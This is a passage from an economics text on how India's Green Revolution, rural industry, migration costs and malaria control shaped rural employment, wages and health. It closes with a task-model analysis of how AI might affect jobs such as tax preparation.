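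The new seeds and irrigation together probably increased farm work in the first two decades, when most of India had few tractors. Machines later probably eliminated a growing share of this added work, but the size of that share is unknown.

Measuring the effect on labour would require the same kind of long-term household records as working out who gained. The records would have to count men's and women's days at each task separately and cover the whole year, so that they included work on the extra crops. They would also need the dates on which each village got HYVs, pumps, tractors, threshers, combines and herbicides. Researchers could then compare villages that had only the seeds, only the machines, both or neither.

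Studies of farm employment would also have to follow migrants. Otherwise, a harvester from Bihar who worked in Punjab would count as extra employment in Punjab and a missing worker in Bihar, and his earnings might not appear in either state's records.

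## How long other work took to absorb rural labour

Machines harmed labourers less where other work was available, but in India such work was slow to appear. Farming employed about 70 percent of workers when the new seed arrived in the mid-1960s. Its share first fell below half in government surveys in 2011-12, about 45 years later, and was still 43 percent in 2025.

### Farming's share of work since 1951

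The table compares farming's share of workers with its share of national output. The employment figures up to 1991 come from the census and the later ones from household surveys, which define a worker differently. In the 2011 census, farming's share of workers was 55 percent, almost six points above the survey figure. The output figures are approximate.

| Year | Farming's share of workers (%) | Farming's share of output (%) |
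|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 70 | 52 |
| 1971 | 70 | 42 |
| 1991 | 65 | 30 |
| 2011-12 | 49 | 18 |
| 2018-19 | 42.5 | 18 |
| 2023-24 | 46 | 18 |

The share of workers in farming did not change between 1951 and 1971. There was no new seed for most of that time, so the seed cannot be the original reason people stayed in farming, though it may have kept some of them there later.

Farming's share of India's output fell much faster than its share of workers. In 1951 the average farm worker produced a little under half as much, by value, as the average worker outside farming. By 2023-24 the figure was about a quarter. Such gaps are common, and Gollin, Lagakos and colleagues (2025), using census data from many countries, found little tendency for them to close over four decades, even as the share of people in farming fell worldwide. In their model, this is because productivity in many countries grew faster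 outside farming, which offset the effect of workers leaving farms.

The number of people working in farming also rose, even as their share of the workforce fell. The census counted 97 million cultivators and farm labourers in 1951, 126 million in 1971 and 263 million in 2011. The National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026) estimates that India had 616 million workers in 2025, of whom 43 percent, or about 265 million, worked in farming.

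Absorption took so long partly because it is hardest at the start, when there are few employers outside farming. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 workers are outside farming and the workforce grows by 2 percent a year. Other employers must then add 20 workers a year, an increase of 6.7 percent, just to stop the number of farm workers from rising. Once 570 of the 1,000 work outside farming, growth of 3.5 percent is enough.

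### The rise after 2019

Farming's share of employment in the surveys rose from 42.5 percent in 2018-19 to 45.6 percent in 2019-20 and 46.5 percent in 2020-21. The lockdown of March 2020 closed building sites and workshops and sent large numbers of migrants back to their villages. But the share was still 46 percent in 2023-24, long after the cities had reopened.

The share of rural women aged 15 and over who reported having work also rose, from 36.7 percent in 2022 to 46.4 percent in 2023, according to the National Statistics Office. Most working women in villages farm. Some of the newly counted women may have started working on family land because another source of income had failed, which would be a sign of distress. Others may have been doing this work all along without interviewers recording it. The figures do not separate the two groups.

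Farming's share fell again, from 44.8 percent in 2024 to 43.0 percent in 2025, but the National Statistics Office redesigned its sample in January 2025 and warns that the two years may not be strictly comparable. Its quarterly surveys since then are a safer guide for comparing the same season in different years. The office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Quarterly Bulletin April–June, 2026* (2026) reports that farming employed 57.7 percent of rural workers in July–September 2025. IANS's *India records increase in employment during July-Sep quarter* (2026) gives 56.7 percent for the same months of 2026. The share fell by one percentage point, so workers seem to be moving out of farming again, though slowly.

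The change from one season to the next is much bigger. Only 52.9 percent of rural workers were in farming in April–June 2026, just before the monsoon crop. Industry, construction and mining employed 24.4 percent, up from 20.9 percent at the end of 2025. Many villagers evidently still divide the year between farming and other work. Women have moved out of farming much less than men. In April–June 2026, 70.7 percent of working women in villages were in farming, compared with 43.9 percent of working men.

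### Factories in 240 villages

National shares cannot show whether the new seed sped up or slowed the move out of farming. Researchers need to compare places where yields rose a lot with places where they rose little. Foster and Rosenzweig did this in a 2004 study of about 240 Indian villages surveyed in 1971, 1982 and 1999.

In 1971, 82 percent of men aged 25 to 44 in these villages worked mainly in farming. That share fell to 73 percent in 1982 and 53 percent in 1999, so most of the decline came after 1982. Factory jobs account for a good part of the decline. The average village had 5.7 factory workers in 1982 and 57 in 1999, and these men had stopped farming without moving to a city.

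Foster and Rosenzweig found more factories where crop yields had risen least, and they attribute this to wages. Tailors and pump mechanics depend on what local farmers spend, as in North Arcot. But a factory that sells all over India doesn't need local customers, so its owner can choose among many villages and will prefer one where wages are low. Good harvests had raised wages in the villages best suited to the new seed, which made those villages less attractive to factory owners.

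Land wealth grew far more where yields grew most, so the new seed enriched landowners in those villages. Factories brought jobs to labourers in other villages. By this account, rural industry narrowed the wage gap between the two kinds of village.

Foster and Rosenzweig estimated that doubling yields raised a village's farm income by 21 percent but its total income by only 5 percent, because non-farm wage income fell by about 25 percent. For example, if a household earned 600 rupees from farming, 300 from non-farm wages and 100 from other sources, its farm income would rise by 126 rupees and its non-farm wages would fall by 75, leaving it 51 rupees, or about 5 percent, better off.

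Because these estimates compare villages, they could show that the seed reduced factory jobs even if the country lost none. Higher wages in one village might have led a factory owner to build in another. Other causes could also have led factories to open in places with poor harvests. From 1971 the government subsidised factories in districts that it classed as backward, and many such districts had gained little from the seed. The government also loosened its control of industry between the last two visits.

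The measurements also have problems. Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, points out that the measure of potential yields relied on estimates from well-informed villagers, who drew on past and current harvests. A village with good roads might have had both better harvests and higher estimates. The first new varieties had also been in use for several years by 1971, so the comparison misses their early effects.

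### Districts that suited the new seed

Moscona tried to avoid these problems by using climate and geography to predict where yields would rise. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has modelled the highest yield each crop could reach under traditional and modern farming, for every square of a global grid with squares about nine kilometres wide. Where the difference between the two yields is large, the new seed could raise output a lot. These estimates don't depend on how rich local farmers were or how well officials did their jobs.

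Moscona combined the FAO's figures for rice, wheat and maize to predict how much farm productivity, measured in calories per hectare, would rise in 271 Indian districts between 1961 and 1981. He then looked at how employment changed in districts where the predicted rise occurred. The prediction matches the actual changes in productivity from 1964 to 1981 but has almost no relationship with those from 1957 to 1964, which indicates that productivity in these districts was not already rising faster than elsewhere before the seed arrived.

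In districts where productivity rose more, more people worked in farming and farmers cultivated more land. Farm wages also rose, after allowing for crop prices, while urban population and manufacturing employment grew less than elsewhere. Compared with an average district, one whose productivity grew faster than in about 84 percent of the others would have farm employment about a quarter of a standard deviation higher and manufacturing employment a fifth of a standard deviation lower. These moderate effects are too small to explain why most Indians were still farming in 1981.

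The shift was strongest in manufacturing, whose products can be sold far from where they are made. Moscona found no clear effect on transport and communication, or on most other services, which have to be near their customers. This fits Foster and Rosenzweig's account of factories and shops, though the two studies use different data and cover different decades.

Moscona also concludes that land ownership became less equal, because the share of farm workers who cultivated their own or rented land fell. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share also falls when farmers hire more labourers. If 60 of 100 farm workers are cultivators and farmers hire 20 more labourers, the share falls from 60 to 50 percent although nobody has lost land.

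Part of the effect on towns came from migration. Net migration into districts where farm productivity had risen a lot was lower, though Moscona could not tell whether fewer people had arrived or more had left. Because people could move, manufacturing that did not develop in one district may have grown in another, and only a comparison of whole countries could show the overall effect.

### A ten-year delay

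Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimate in *Two Blades of Grass* that income per person in developing countries would have been 17 percent lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had started ten years later. The loss would have averaged $1,273 a year across 90 countries, and $392 in the least developed of them.

They reached this figure in two steps. International research centres released new varieties of different crops in different years. New wheat and rice varieties came in 1965 and maize soon after, but most improved beans and lentils did not arrive until the 1980s. Gollin and colleagues compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with the yields of other crops in the same country and year. A drought or a new fertiliser subsidy would affect both, so it should not distort the comparison. New varieties raised the annual growth of yields by up to 1.3 percentage points, with no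 sign of a trend before their release.

Gollin and colleagues then weighted these gains by what each country grew before the Green Revolution. A country that mainly grew rice would get a large early boost, while one that mainly grew cassava would get a small one much later. Across the sample, the new varieties raised food yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. The researchers used the differences between countries to estimate how the boost affected incomes.

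It may seem odd that better grain could raise the income of a whole country so much. Their explanation is that higher yields let people leave farming. In their simplest model, a country trades no food and everybody eats a fixed amount, so higher yields mean that fewer farmers can feed the population. The rest go to work in factories, where they produce more. For small changes,

Growth in income per person ≈ (*m* / *y*) × *a* × growth in yields,

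where *m* is the value of what a factory worker produces, *y* is average income and *a* is farming's share of workers. Suppose that 70 percent of workers farm and a factory worker produces 1.5 times the average. A 10 percent rise in yields then lets 7 in every 100 workers leave farming, and income rises by about 10.5 percent. Food made up 55 percent of output in this example, so if everyone had stayed in farming and eaten or sold the extra grain at the old price, income would have risen by only 5.5 percent.

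Gollin and colleagues also found that the Green Revolution lowered birth rates, which raised the working-age share of the population. That increase accounts for about a fifth of the estimated effect on income. In their study, countries tended to farm less land, the opposite of what Moscona found.

### Why the two studies disagree

Moscona repeated his analysis across countries, using the years 1960 to 1990 and a wider range of crops. Countries where farm productivity rose more ended up with more workers in farming and a smaller share of people in towns. The estimated average effect on national income was negative, though for income per person the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

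In Moscona's view, better harvests can hold back a country's economy if it trades a lot. When yields rise in a closed economy, farmers soon run out of customers, and some have to find other work. If they can sell the surplus abroad, farming pays better and keeps its workers, while imports replace goods from local factories. This may reduce income in the long run, because factories become more productive with experience and the country gets less of that experience. The economist Kiminori Matsuyama set out this argument in 1992. It is also why eighteenth-century England, where better farming seems to have helped industry, could be a poor guide to later cases.

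The data give the idea some support. Among 72 countries with trade figures for 1960, higher farm productivity raised income in the quarter least open to trade and reduced it in those more open than the median. Similarly, in the quarter of Indian districts least involved in trade, judging by the share of workers in commerce in 1961, better harvests were associated with faster growth of towns.

Trade could therefore explain part of the disagreement. Moscona suggests that the other study mainly captures large, fairly closed countries, since those most influenced how fast the world adopted each new crop. But he was commenting on a 2018 draft, which relied on how widely countries had planted the new varieties. He also objected to that measure, because planting may have depended on how well countries' economies were doing. Gollin and colleagues have since revised the paper substantially, and the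 2021 version relies on release dates, which individual countries did not control.

Moscona also objects that countries that grew rice in 1960 may have been on a different economic path from those that grew cassava, and this objection still applies. Many of the rice-growing countries were in East and South-East Asia, where economies later grew quickly for reasons that had little to do with seed. Release dates alone cannot remove that difference. But Moscona's own method has a similar weakness. The FAO's figures for modern farming assume fertiliser and machinery as well as better seed, and land that suits all three may differ in other ways.

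Moscona's study also ends earlier, in 1990, while the study by Gollin and colleagues continues to 2010. If much of the benefit came from smaller families and from people slowly leaving farming, the shorter study would have missed a large part of it.

Gollin and colleagues' estimate is probably the better guide to the direction of the effect on national income, because it covers more time and Moscona's country-level results are imprecise. The 17 percent figure is much less certain, and it is an average over 90 countries, so it does not show what India would have lost. Moscona's evidence is better on the movement of workers within India, because he observed districts directly.

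Both could be right about India. Its districts traded with one another, and grain from Punjab fed cities hundreds of miles away. The country as a whole was fairly closed to foreign trade, which was worth only about a tenth of national income in 1960. The new seed could have kept people farming in Punjab while cheaper food helped the rest of the economy grow.

Indian farming did not release workers as the simple model predicts. The number of people to feed was growing fast, and some of the extra grain replaced imports. The minimum support price also meant that farmers with a surplus did not have to look for other work when buyers had enough grain.

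### Soy in Brazil

Genetically engineered soy had the opposite effect on workers in Brazil. In 2003 the country legalised soy that could survive a common weedkiller. Farmers could now spray a whole field without killing the crop, and many stopped ploughing before they sowed. They needed far fewer workers per hectare.

In 2016, the economists Paula Bustos, Bruno Caprettini and Jacopo Ponticelli compared Brazilian municipalities, using FAO figures to identify where the new soy would raise yields most. In those places farming used less labour and employment in industry grew faster. They also studied maize, which many farmers had begun to grow as a second crop each year. Growing the second crop took more labour, and industry grew more slowly where maize did best. Moscona considers the maize result similar to his own for India. He says the soy result differs because the new soy saved a lot of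 labour, while most Green Revolution technology needed more.

This comparison is persuasive because both crops were grown in the same country at about the same time, under the same labour laws and trade policy. It suggests that rising yields alone do not move people into or out of farming. The effect depends largely on whether the new farming method needs more labour or less.

Brazil's experience does not show that India needed labour-replacing seed in 1966. By 2003 about four-fifths of Brazilians lived in towns, and industry had to absorb a fairly small number of farm workers. In India, seven in ten workers were farming when the new wheat arrived. Afridi and colleagues found that Indian women who later lost farm work to tractors did not find other jobs. Bustos and others later found that even in Brazil, the former farm workers went mostly into industries that innovated little, which slowed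 the growth of manufacturing productivity.

### Industrial policy and the demand for factory workers

The seed was at most one influence on how fast Indians left farming. Government policy towards industry probably mattered more. From 1956 India put much of its public investment into steel, machinery and other heavy industries, which employ few people for the money invested. Until 1991 most large firms needed a licence to build or expand a factory. From 1967 the government also reserved a growing list of products for small firms. The list included clothing, while South Korea and Taiwan were moving large numbers of farm workers into big factories that made clothes for export.

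The best evidence about these rules comes from their removal. Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison found that after the government took many products off the reserved list, employment and wages grew faster between 2000 and 2007 in the districts most affected. The tenfold rise in factory workers in Foster and Rosenzweig's villages is consistent with this finding, because it happened while the government was relaxing its licences. But researchers did not visit the villages between 1982 and 1999, so it is unclear whether most of the rise came before or after the main reforms of 1991.

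The effect of labour law is more disputed. Large firms needed official permission to dismiss workers, which may have made them reluctant to hire. In 2004 Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that registered factories had lower output and employment in states that had changed their labour laws in workers' favour. Aditya Bhattacharjea argued that they had misclassified some of the changes, which makes their well-known finding less secure.

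Manufacturing's share of Indian employment rose only slightly, although factory output grew many times over. The share was about a tenth in the early 1980s and, according to the National Statistics Office, 12.1 percent in 2025. Construction employed almost as many people in 2025, at 12.0 percent, and trade, hotels and restaurants employed 12.9 percent.

Where factory owners chose to locate also suggests that demand for labour was weak. In Foster and Rosenzweig's account, they could go to places where wages were low and find enough workers. If workers had been scarce, factory owners would have had to raise wages to draw people out of the rich farming districts.

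Much of the work people found was insecure. In 2025 a man doing casual labour earned 455 rupees a day on average, while a man with a regular job earned 24,217 rupees a month. Even if the casual labourer had worked all 30 days of a month, he would have earned only 56 percent as much. Casual work may help a villager with a small plot through the slack months without paying well enough to justify giving up the land. This helps to explain why so many people still go back to farming every monsoon.

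Official unemployment figures show little of this. Rural unemployment was only 2.4 percent in 2025, lower than in towns. Poor people can rarely afford to do nothing, so someone without a proper job usually helps on the family farm or sells things by the road, and the survey counts that as work. More than half of all workers were self-employed.

### Schooling

In 1961 fewer than three Indians in ten could read, which must have limited the jobs that villagers could take, but lack of schooling may not have been the main obstacle. Moscona found that male literacy rose faster, and more villages got a middle school, in districts where farm productivity grew most. Manufacturing employment still grew more slowly in those districts. Better schooling was not enough when farming paid relatively well and factories were opening elsewhere. Factory work often needs little formal education, and the farm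 workers who filled East Asia's clothing factories had usually not finished secondary school.

Schooling mattered more for the services that grew quickly after 1991. Jobs in information technology went mostly to graduates, and very few children of farm labourers had degrees.

In recent years the shortage of jobs seems to have been more serious than the shortage of education. The National Statistics Office put unemployment among people with at least secondary education at 6.5 percent in 2025, about twice the rate for all workers. Educated people can often rely on their families while they wait for a suitable job, so the comparison exaggerates how much worse their prospects are. But if employers were short of educated workers, fewer of these people would have to wait.

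### The cost of moving

City wages in India have long been well above village wages, even after allowing for the higher cost of living, but few men move to cities permanently. Kaivan Munshi and Mark Rosenzweig argued in 2016 that caste networks are one reason. Families of the same caste lend to each other when someone falls ill or a harvest fails. A man who moves away is harder to hold to his promises, so his relatives may lose that help. Munshi and Rosenzweig found that men were less likely to leave when their family relied more on the network.

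An experiment in Bangladesh suggests that small sums can matter too. Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak offered poor rural households about $8.50, roughly the price of a return bus ticket, if someone went to look for work in the hungry season before the harvest. The share of households that sent a migrant rose from 36 to 58 percent, and many sent one again the next year without payment. Families who had never sent a migrant seem to have feared losing the fare. A charity later ran the scheme on a much larger scale, but it did not raise migration.

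This evidence is mainly about seasonal work, and it comes from long after the first new seeds were introduced. Moving for work also depends on there being jobs at the destination. A bus ticket helps one family reach a building site, but if thousands of families get one, the site may have no vacancies or may pay less. A government guarantee of paid work in the village can also reduce migration by making it less necessary to leave.

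No study has measured how much each of these obstacles contributed. Researchers would need districts where the government removed one obstacle at a time, for example by lifting limits on factories without also building roads or schools. The studies of product reservation come closest to this, and they are one reason to think that industrial policy was a major cause. The cost of moving helps explain why the gap between village and city wages lasted, but not why the factories that did come to villages mostly came after 1982.

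## What the health campaigns did to survival and the supply of labour

Villagers moved into other work slowly, partly because their number grew every year. One reason for that growth was that fewer were dying young. In its malaria plan for 2012–17, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare reports that life expectancy in India rose from 33 to 67 years over about fifty years, while infant deaths fell from 148 to 44 per 1,000 births. The campaign against malaria produced some of the earliest gains, and it reached the landless as well as farmers.

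### The fall and return of malaria

At independence in 1947, India had about 75 million cases of malaria a year in a population of 344 million. Official estimates put deaths at 800,000 to 1 million a year. From 1953, teams sprayed houses and cattle sheds with DDT twice a year. Cutler, Fung and colleagues (2010), in *Early-life Malaria Exposure and Adult Outcomes*, report that the spraying programme protected about 112 million people by 1956 and covered the whole country by 1960–61.

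A family needed no land, loan or well to benefit from the spraying, because the sprayers treated labourers' huts just as they treated landowners' houses. Cutler and colleagues found almost no correlation between how malarial a district had been and the share of its cropland planted with HYVs in 1970, so many districts that gained little from the new seed had already gained from the spraying.

The table shows reported cases. Most of the figures come from the ministry. The 1961 and 1973 figures come from the health minister's statement to the lower house of parliament, in the Lok Sabha's *Reported spreading of Malaria* (1974), and the 1970 figure comes from Malaria Site, a website about the disease.

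| Year | Malaria cases |
|---|---|
| Before 1953 | about 75 million a year (estimate) |
| 1961 | 49,151 |
| 1965 | about 100,000 |
| 1970 | 694,017 |
| 1973 | almost 1.5 million |
| 1976 | 6.46 million |
| 1987 | 1.66 million |
| 1996 | 3.03 million |
| 2011 | 1.31 million |

The first figure is an estimate of everyone who fell ill, while the later ones count only infections the health services detected. *Burden of Malaria in India* (2007) compares official counts with separate surveys in a few states and finds that the official counts missed 68 to 98 percent of cases. Even if officials missed 98 percent in 1965, there were only 5 million cases, far fewer than before the campaign. But if they missed just 68 percent in 1976, there were 20 million, so the disease may have come back much more strongly than the table suggests.

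The health minister, Karan Singh, told parliament in April 1974 that malaria cases had been rising since 1964. He blamed mosquitoes' resistance to insecticides, poor surveillance by the states, and shortages of insecticide and money. As mosquitoes became resistant to one chemical, the programme had to switch to a more expensive one, and the price of imported insecticides had just risen sharply.

One member of parliament cited an official committee that had found bad spraying, inadequate laboratories and delays in examining blood samples. Another said that the states had failed at the last stage of the programme, keeping malaria away once the main spraying was over, and that the programme's workers cared little about infections among tribal people. The malaria parasite was also developing drug resistance. In 1973 researchers in Assam reported India's first cases of *Plasmodium falciparum*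 malaria, the deadlier form, that resisted chloroquine, the standard drug.

Malaria control therefore needed continual upkeep, much as wheat breeders had to keep replacing varieties as rust evolved. The government gave up the goal of eradication in practice in 1977 and officially in 1997. Progress has since resumed, with cases falling by 80.5 percent between 2015 and 2023, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Towards a Malaria-Free India* (2025).

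### The children who grew up without malaria

Cutler and colleagues asked whether people who escaped malaria as small children were better off as adults. They used a 1948 government map that divided India into six categories of malaria risk and a 1987 survey of rural households. Across 417 districts, they compared people born before the campaign (up to 1952) with people born after it (from 1962). If the campaign helped, the younger group should have gained more in the districts that had the most malaria before it.

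Only 7 percent of survey respondents reported a wage, so the researchers measured living standards by household consumption per person, including food that families grew themselves. For men, the gain in consumption was 3 to 13 percent larger in the most malarial districts than in the least malarial, depending on the method. For women, there was no clear gain.

Schooling does not explain the men's gain, since neither their literacy nor their completion of primary school clearly improved. Better health need not increase schooling, because a healthier boy can learn more in class but can also do more work in the fields, which gives his parents a reason to take him out of school. For women, one method suggested that literacy and primary schooling each rose by nearly 5 percentage points in the most malarial districts relative to the least, but other methods showed no such gain.

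The most likely reason for the difference between men and women is that men were more likely to do paid work. Over 90 percent of men were in the labour force at most ages between 20 and 60, while the share of women did not exceed 50 percent at any age. Better health could therefore raise men's earnings more easily than women's. But a household's total consumption does not show how its members divide food and money, and a woman who was no longer ill with fever benefited even if her family spent no more.

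Two checks support the result for men. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the campaign had happened ten years earlier, and they found no gain in towns, where malaria had been rare. Their most demanding test, which allowed each district its own trend, gave a similar estimate but was too imprecise to rule out zero. The men who had benefited were only about 20 to 25 when surveyed in 1987, near the start of their working lives.

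Cutler and colleagues concluded that malaria control was well worth its cost but unlikely to be a major cause of economic growth. Their method compares districts, so it would miss any fall in wages that affected every district equally. Wages could have fallen in this way because the campaigns also increased the number of workers.

### More workers competing for more work

Birth rates stayed high for years after death rates began to fall. India's population grew by about 13 percent in the 1940s, according to the census, and by about 25 percent in each of the 1960s and 1970s. From the late 1960s, large numbers of young people who had survived childhood were looking for work in the villages where HYVs and irrigation were creating more work.

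The supply of hired labour can grow faster than the population, because families whose plots have become too small also look for wage work. If they sell their land to a larger farm, fewer people usually work on it afterwards. Some who cannot find farm work turn to village trades, where they compete with people who are already poor.

Osmani roughly estimated that in rural Bangladesh, between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, the new seed raised the demand for hired labour by nearly 15 percent, while the number of households living on wages rose by about 60 percent. Food production grew faster than the population over the same period, but the demand for labour grew far too little to employ the extra people at the old wage.

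The table uses the wage formula to show how wages change if the number of workers stays the same, grows by 25 percent, as India's population did in the 1970s, or grows by 37 percent, which is possible if struggling small farmers also start looking for paid work. It assumes that new farming methods raise the demand for labour by 40 percent and that the elasticities of demand and supply are both 0.5.

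| Growth in number of workers | Change in daily wage | Change in total days worked | Change in earnings per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +40% | +20% | +68% |
| 25% | +15% | +32.5% | +22% |
| 37% | +3% | +38.5% | +4% |

In the last row, the wage rises by (40 − 37) / (0.5 + 0.5), or 3 percent. Different elasticities would change the size of the wage increases but not their ratio, so a 37 percent increase in the number of workers always cancels 37/40, or 92.5 percent, of the wage increase.

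Employers do much better in the last row than in the first. They pay 43 percent more in total wages for 38.5 percent more work, whereas with no growth in the workforce they would pay 68 percent more for only 20 percent more work. Population growth can therefore pass much of the gain from better seed to landowners, even if the seed needs a lot of labour. A labourer in the last row might reasonably conclude that the new farming had done nothing for wages, when without it they would have fallen by 37 percent. (The formula is only approximate for changes this large.)

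Malaria control caused only a small part of this growth in the workforce. Malaria killed some 800,000 people a year in a population of 344 million, or 0.23 percent. Preventing all of these deaths for ten years would have made the population about 2.3 percent larger, not counting any children the survivors had. Without those extra people, the wage increase in the last row would be a little over 5 percent instead of 3 percent. Most malaria in India came from *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that often makes people ill but rarely kills them. High birth rates and the decline of other causes of death must explain most of the population growth.

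The new seed eventually slowed population growth. Gollin and colleagues found that it lowered birth rates, and they estimate that a ten-year delay would have left developing countries with 223 million more people in 2010. They saw no sign that population growth had cancelled out the extra food. The lower birth rates did not help labourers at first, because a child not born in 1975 would not have competed for farm work until about 1990.

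### Whether longer lives raised incomes

Better health could raise or lower average income, because it can make workers both more productive and more numerous. Acemoglu and Johnson tested this with data from 47 countries in *Disease and Development* (2007). From the 1940s, penicillin, DDT and other new ways of controlling disease spread around the world within a few years. Countries that had lost more people to the diseases these could control had more to gain. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used each country's deaths from these diseases around 1940 to predict how much its life expectancy would rise, then looked at what happened to its population and income.

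A 1 percent rise in life expectancy increased population by 1.7 to 2 percent over 40 to 60 years. Total output rose much less, and the estimate is too imprecise to show that it changed at all. Income per person was about 1.3 percent lower in 1980 than it would otherwise have been. The result was similar when counting only people of working age, so a larger number of children does not by itself explain the lower income.

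Their model explains how this could happen. For a 1 percent rise in life expectancy,

Change in income per person ≈ *w* × *h* − (1 − *w*) × *n*,

where *h* is the percentage by which better health raises each worker's productivity, *n* is the percentage growth in population, and *w* is labour's share of output. The rest of output goes to the owners of land and capital, such as machinery, whose supply the formula treats as fixed. If *w* is 0.6 and *n* is 1.8, population growth lowers income per person by 0.72 percent. Health must then raise productivity by 1.2 percent for people to be no worse off on average.

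A country can build more machines as its workforce grows, but it cannot easily add good land. If land's share of output is 0.2 and investment eventually catches up, productivity has to rise by only 0.6 percent to break even. This drawback of a larger population almost disappears in an economy with very little farming. India in the 1960s was close to the opposite case, since most of its workers farmed.

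The main published objection, from Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013) in *Disease and Development Revisited*, is that countries where people were already healthy in 1940 grew faster afterwards because of that earlier health. A child who avoids serious illness becomes a more productive worker only fifteen or twenty years later. The healthier countries also had the least room to improve, so slow gains in life expectancy would go with fast economic growth even if better health was good for growth.

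When Bloom and colleagues added life expectancy in 1940 to a simple version of the analysis, the estimated effect of longer lives on income changed from negative to positive. They did not claim this proved the effect was positive. Their stronger argument is that, once 1940 life expectancy is included, Acemoglu and Johnson's measure of disease no longer predicts which countries' life expectancy improved most, so it cannot be used to isolate the effect of that improvement.

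In a reply also called *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) used data going back to 1900 to allow for delayed effects of earlier health, and still found no evidence that longer lives had raised income per person. The dispute is hard to settle with these data because life expectancy in 1940 and its later improvement have a correlation of −0.97. Countries that started with lower life expectancy nearly always gained more, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The evidence that longer lives increased population is stronger than the evidence that they reduced average income. Bloom and colleagues agree that economists have to take the population increase into account.

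### Counting the people who survived

Both sides studied average income, which leaves out the most important benefit, survival. Suppose a village has 100 labourers who each earn 1,000 rupees a year. A health campaign saves another ten who would have died as children. With more people looking for work, everyone's pay falls to 950 rupees, so average income is 5 percent lower. But ten more people are alive and earning a living, and their parents have been spared the death of a child.

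The other 100 labourers really are 50 rupees worse off, and the fall in the average wage captures their loss well, but not what the campaign did for poor people as a whole, because the earlier average leaves out the people who would have died without it. Acemoglu and Johnson similarly regard better health as a great benefit to poor countries and note that the health campaigns were never intended to raise output per person. They add that India's income per person in 1998 was about the same as Britain's in 1820, but that life expectancy was about 60 in India and only about 40 in Britain.

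Counting survival changes the answer to who gained from the technologies that reached Indian villages after 1950. A landless family whose daily wage hardly rose may still have gained a great deal if four of its children lived instead of three. Most of the debate over the Green Revolution relies on wage records, which would not show this gain.

### What the new crops did to health

The seed also affected survival directly. In 2020 Prashant Bharadwaj and co-authors found that infant mortality fell in India as farmers adopted HYVs. The result held among children of the same mother, so many of the lasting differences between families can't explain it. Rural children, boys and children from low castes benefited most. The gains to low-caste children matter especially here because most farm labourers were Dalits.

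The fertiliser that the seed needed did some harm. In 2014 Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon studied farm chemicals in Indian water, whose concentrations rise and fall with the planting season. States plant their main crops at different times, so Brainerd and Menon could separate the effect of the chemicals from the effect of the season. Children exposed to higher concentrations very early in development had worse health, and the harm was greatest among the children of poor, uneducated rural women. The two findings are compatible, since better harvests could save more infants than polluted water killed.

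Diet may have harmed health more slowly. Singh, in *The long shadow of development and political transformations* (2025), compared districts whose climate suited high-yielding wheat and rice with districts whose climate did not. The suitable districts produced many more calories but fewer pulses and millets, and therefore less of some nutrients. Singh's *From Blessing to Burden* adds that people who were small children in the suitable districts after the new seed arrived grew up shorter and had higher rates of metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions including high blood pressure and high blood sugar that often leads to diabetes and heart disease. Sheetal Sekhri and Gauri Kartini Shastry have also linked early exposure to the new crops with more chronic disease in adulthood.

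The evidence on crops is more direct than the evidence on diets, because families in a district that stops growing lentils can buy them from elsewhere, although poor families may eat fewer if the price rises. Better infant survival could also explain the finding on height. If the new seed kept weaker infants alive, some of them would have grown into shorter adults, and average height could have fallen even if no child grew less than before.

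## Whether AI affects workers as the seeds did or as the tractors did

Pay in Indian villages depended on whether the demand for labour grew faster than the number of people looking for work. AI can hold down pay much as a growing workforce does, because employers who can buy the same work from a machine need fewer people at the old wage. AI could also make people's work more valuable, as heavier crops did for the people who harvested them.

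### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually analyse this with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in its current form. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. New technology displaces people from the tasks that a machine does more cheaply. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, which would create more work in the tasks people still do. It can also create new tasks, such as checking the machine's work.

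*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) divides tax preparation into gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the return. Suppose a return takes four hours and AI takes over two of them, mostly calculation and data entry. If labour is the firm's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, the price of a return also halves.

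The number of preparers then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Halving the price multiplies sales by 0.5^(−*e*). Each sale needs half the labour, so employment is multiplied by

0.5 × 0.5^(−*e*) = 0.5^(1 − *e*).

If *e* is 0.5, sales rise by 41 percent and the industry needs 29 percent fewer preparers. If *e* is 1.5, sales nearly triple and the industry needs 41 percent more preparers.

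But firms may keep some of the saving. The table shows the factor by which employment changes when the labour needed per return halves and the price falls by different amounts.

| Elasticity of demand | Price falls 50% | Price falls 25% | Price does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

If the price does not change, customers have no reason to buy more, so half the jobs disappear however elastic demand is. The owners will spend or invest what they save, which creates work somewhere, but probably not for tax preparers.

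French employers expect something close to the last column. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, without significantly lowering their selling prices. They could be wrong about prices, since competitors with the same tools may undercut them.

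New tasks can also reduce job losses. If somebody has to spend half an hour checking each AI-assisted return, labour per return falls by 37.5 percent instead of 50. With full pass-through to prices and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the industry keeps 79 percent of its preparers instead of 71.

The formula becomes unreliable when AI does nearly all the work. If AI did 95 percent of it and *e* stayed at 1.5, employment would be 4.5 times as high, but only if customers bought 89 times as many tax returns. Demand for most products levels off long before that. The economist James Bessen found that employment in American cotton weaving, steel and car making grew for decades while machines made workers more productive, then fell once customers had most of what they wanted. If AI does every task, extra demand creates no work for preparers.

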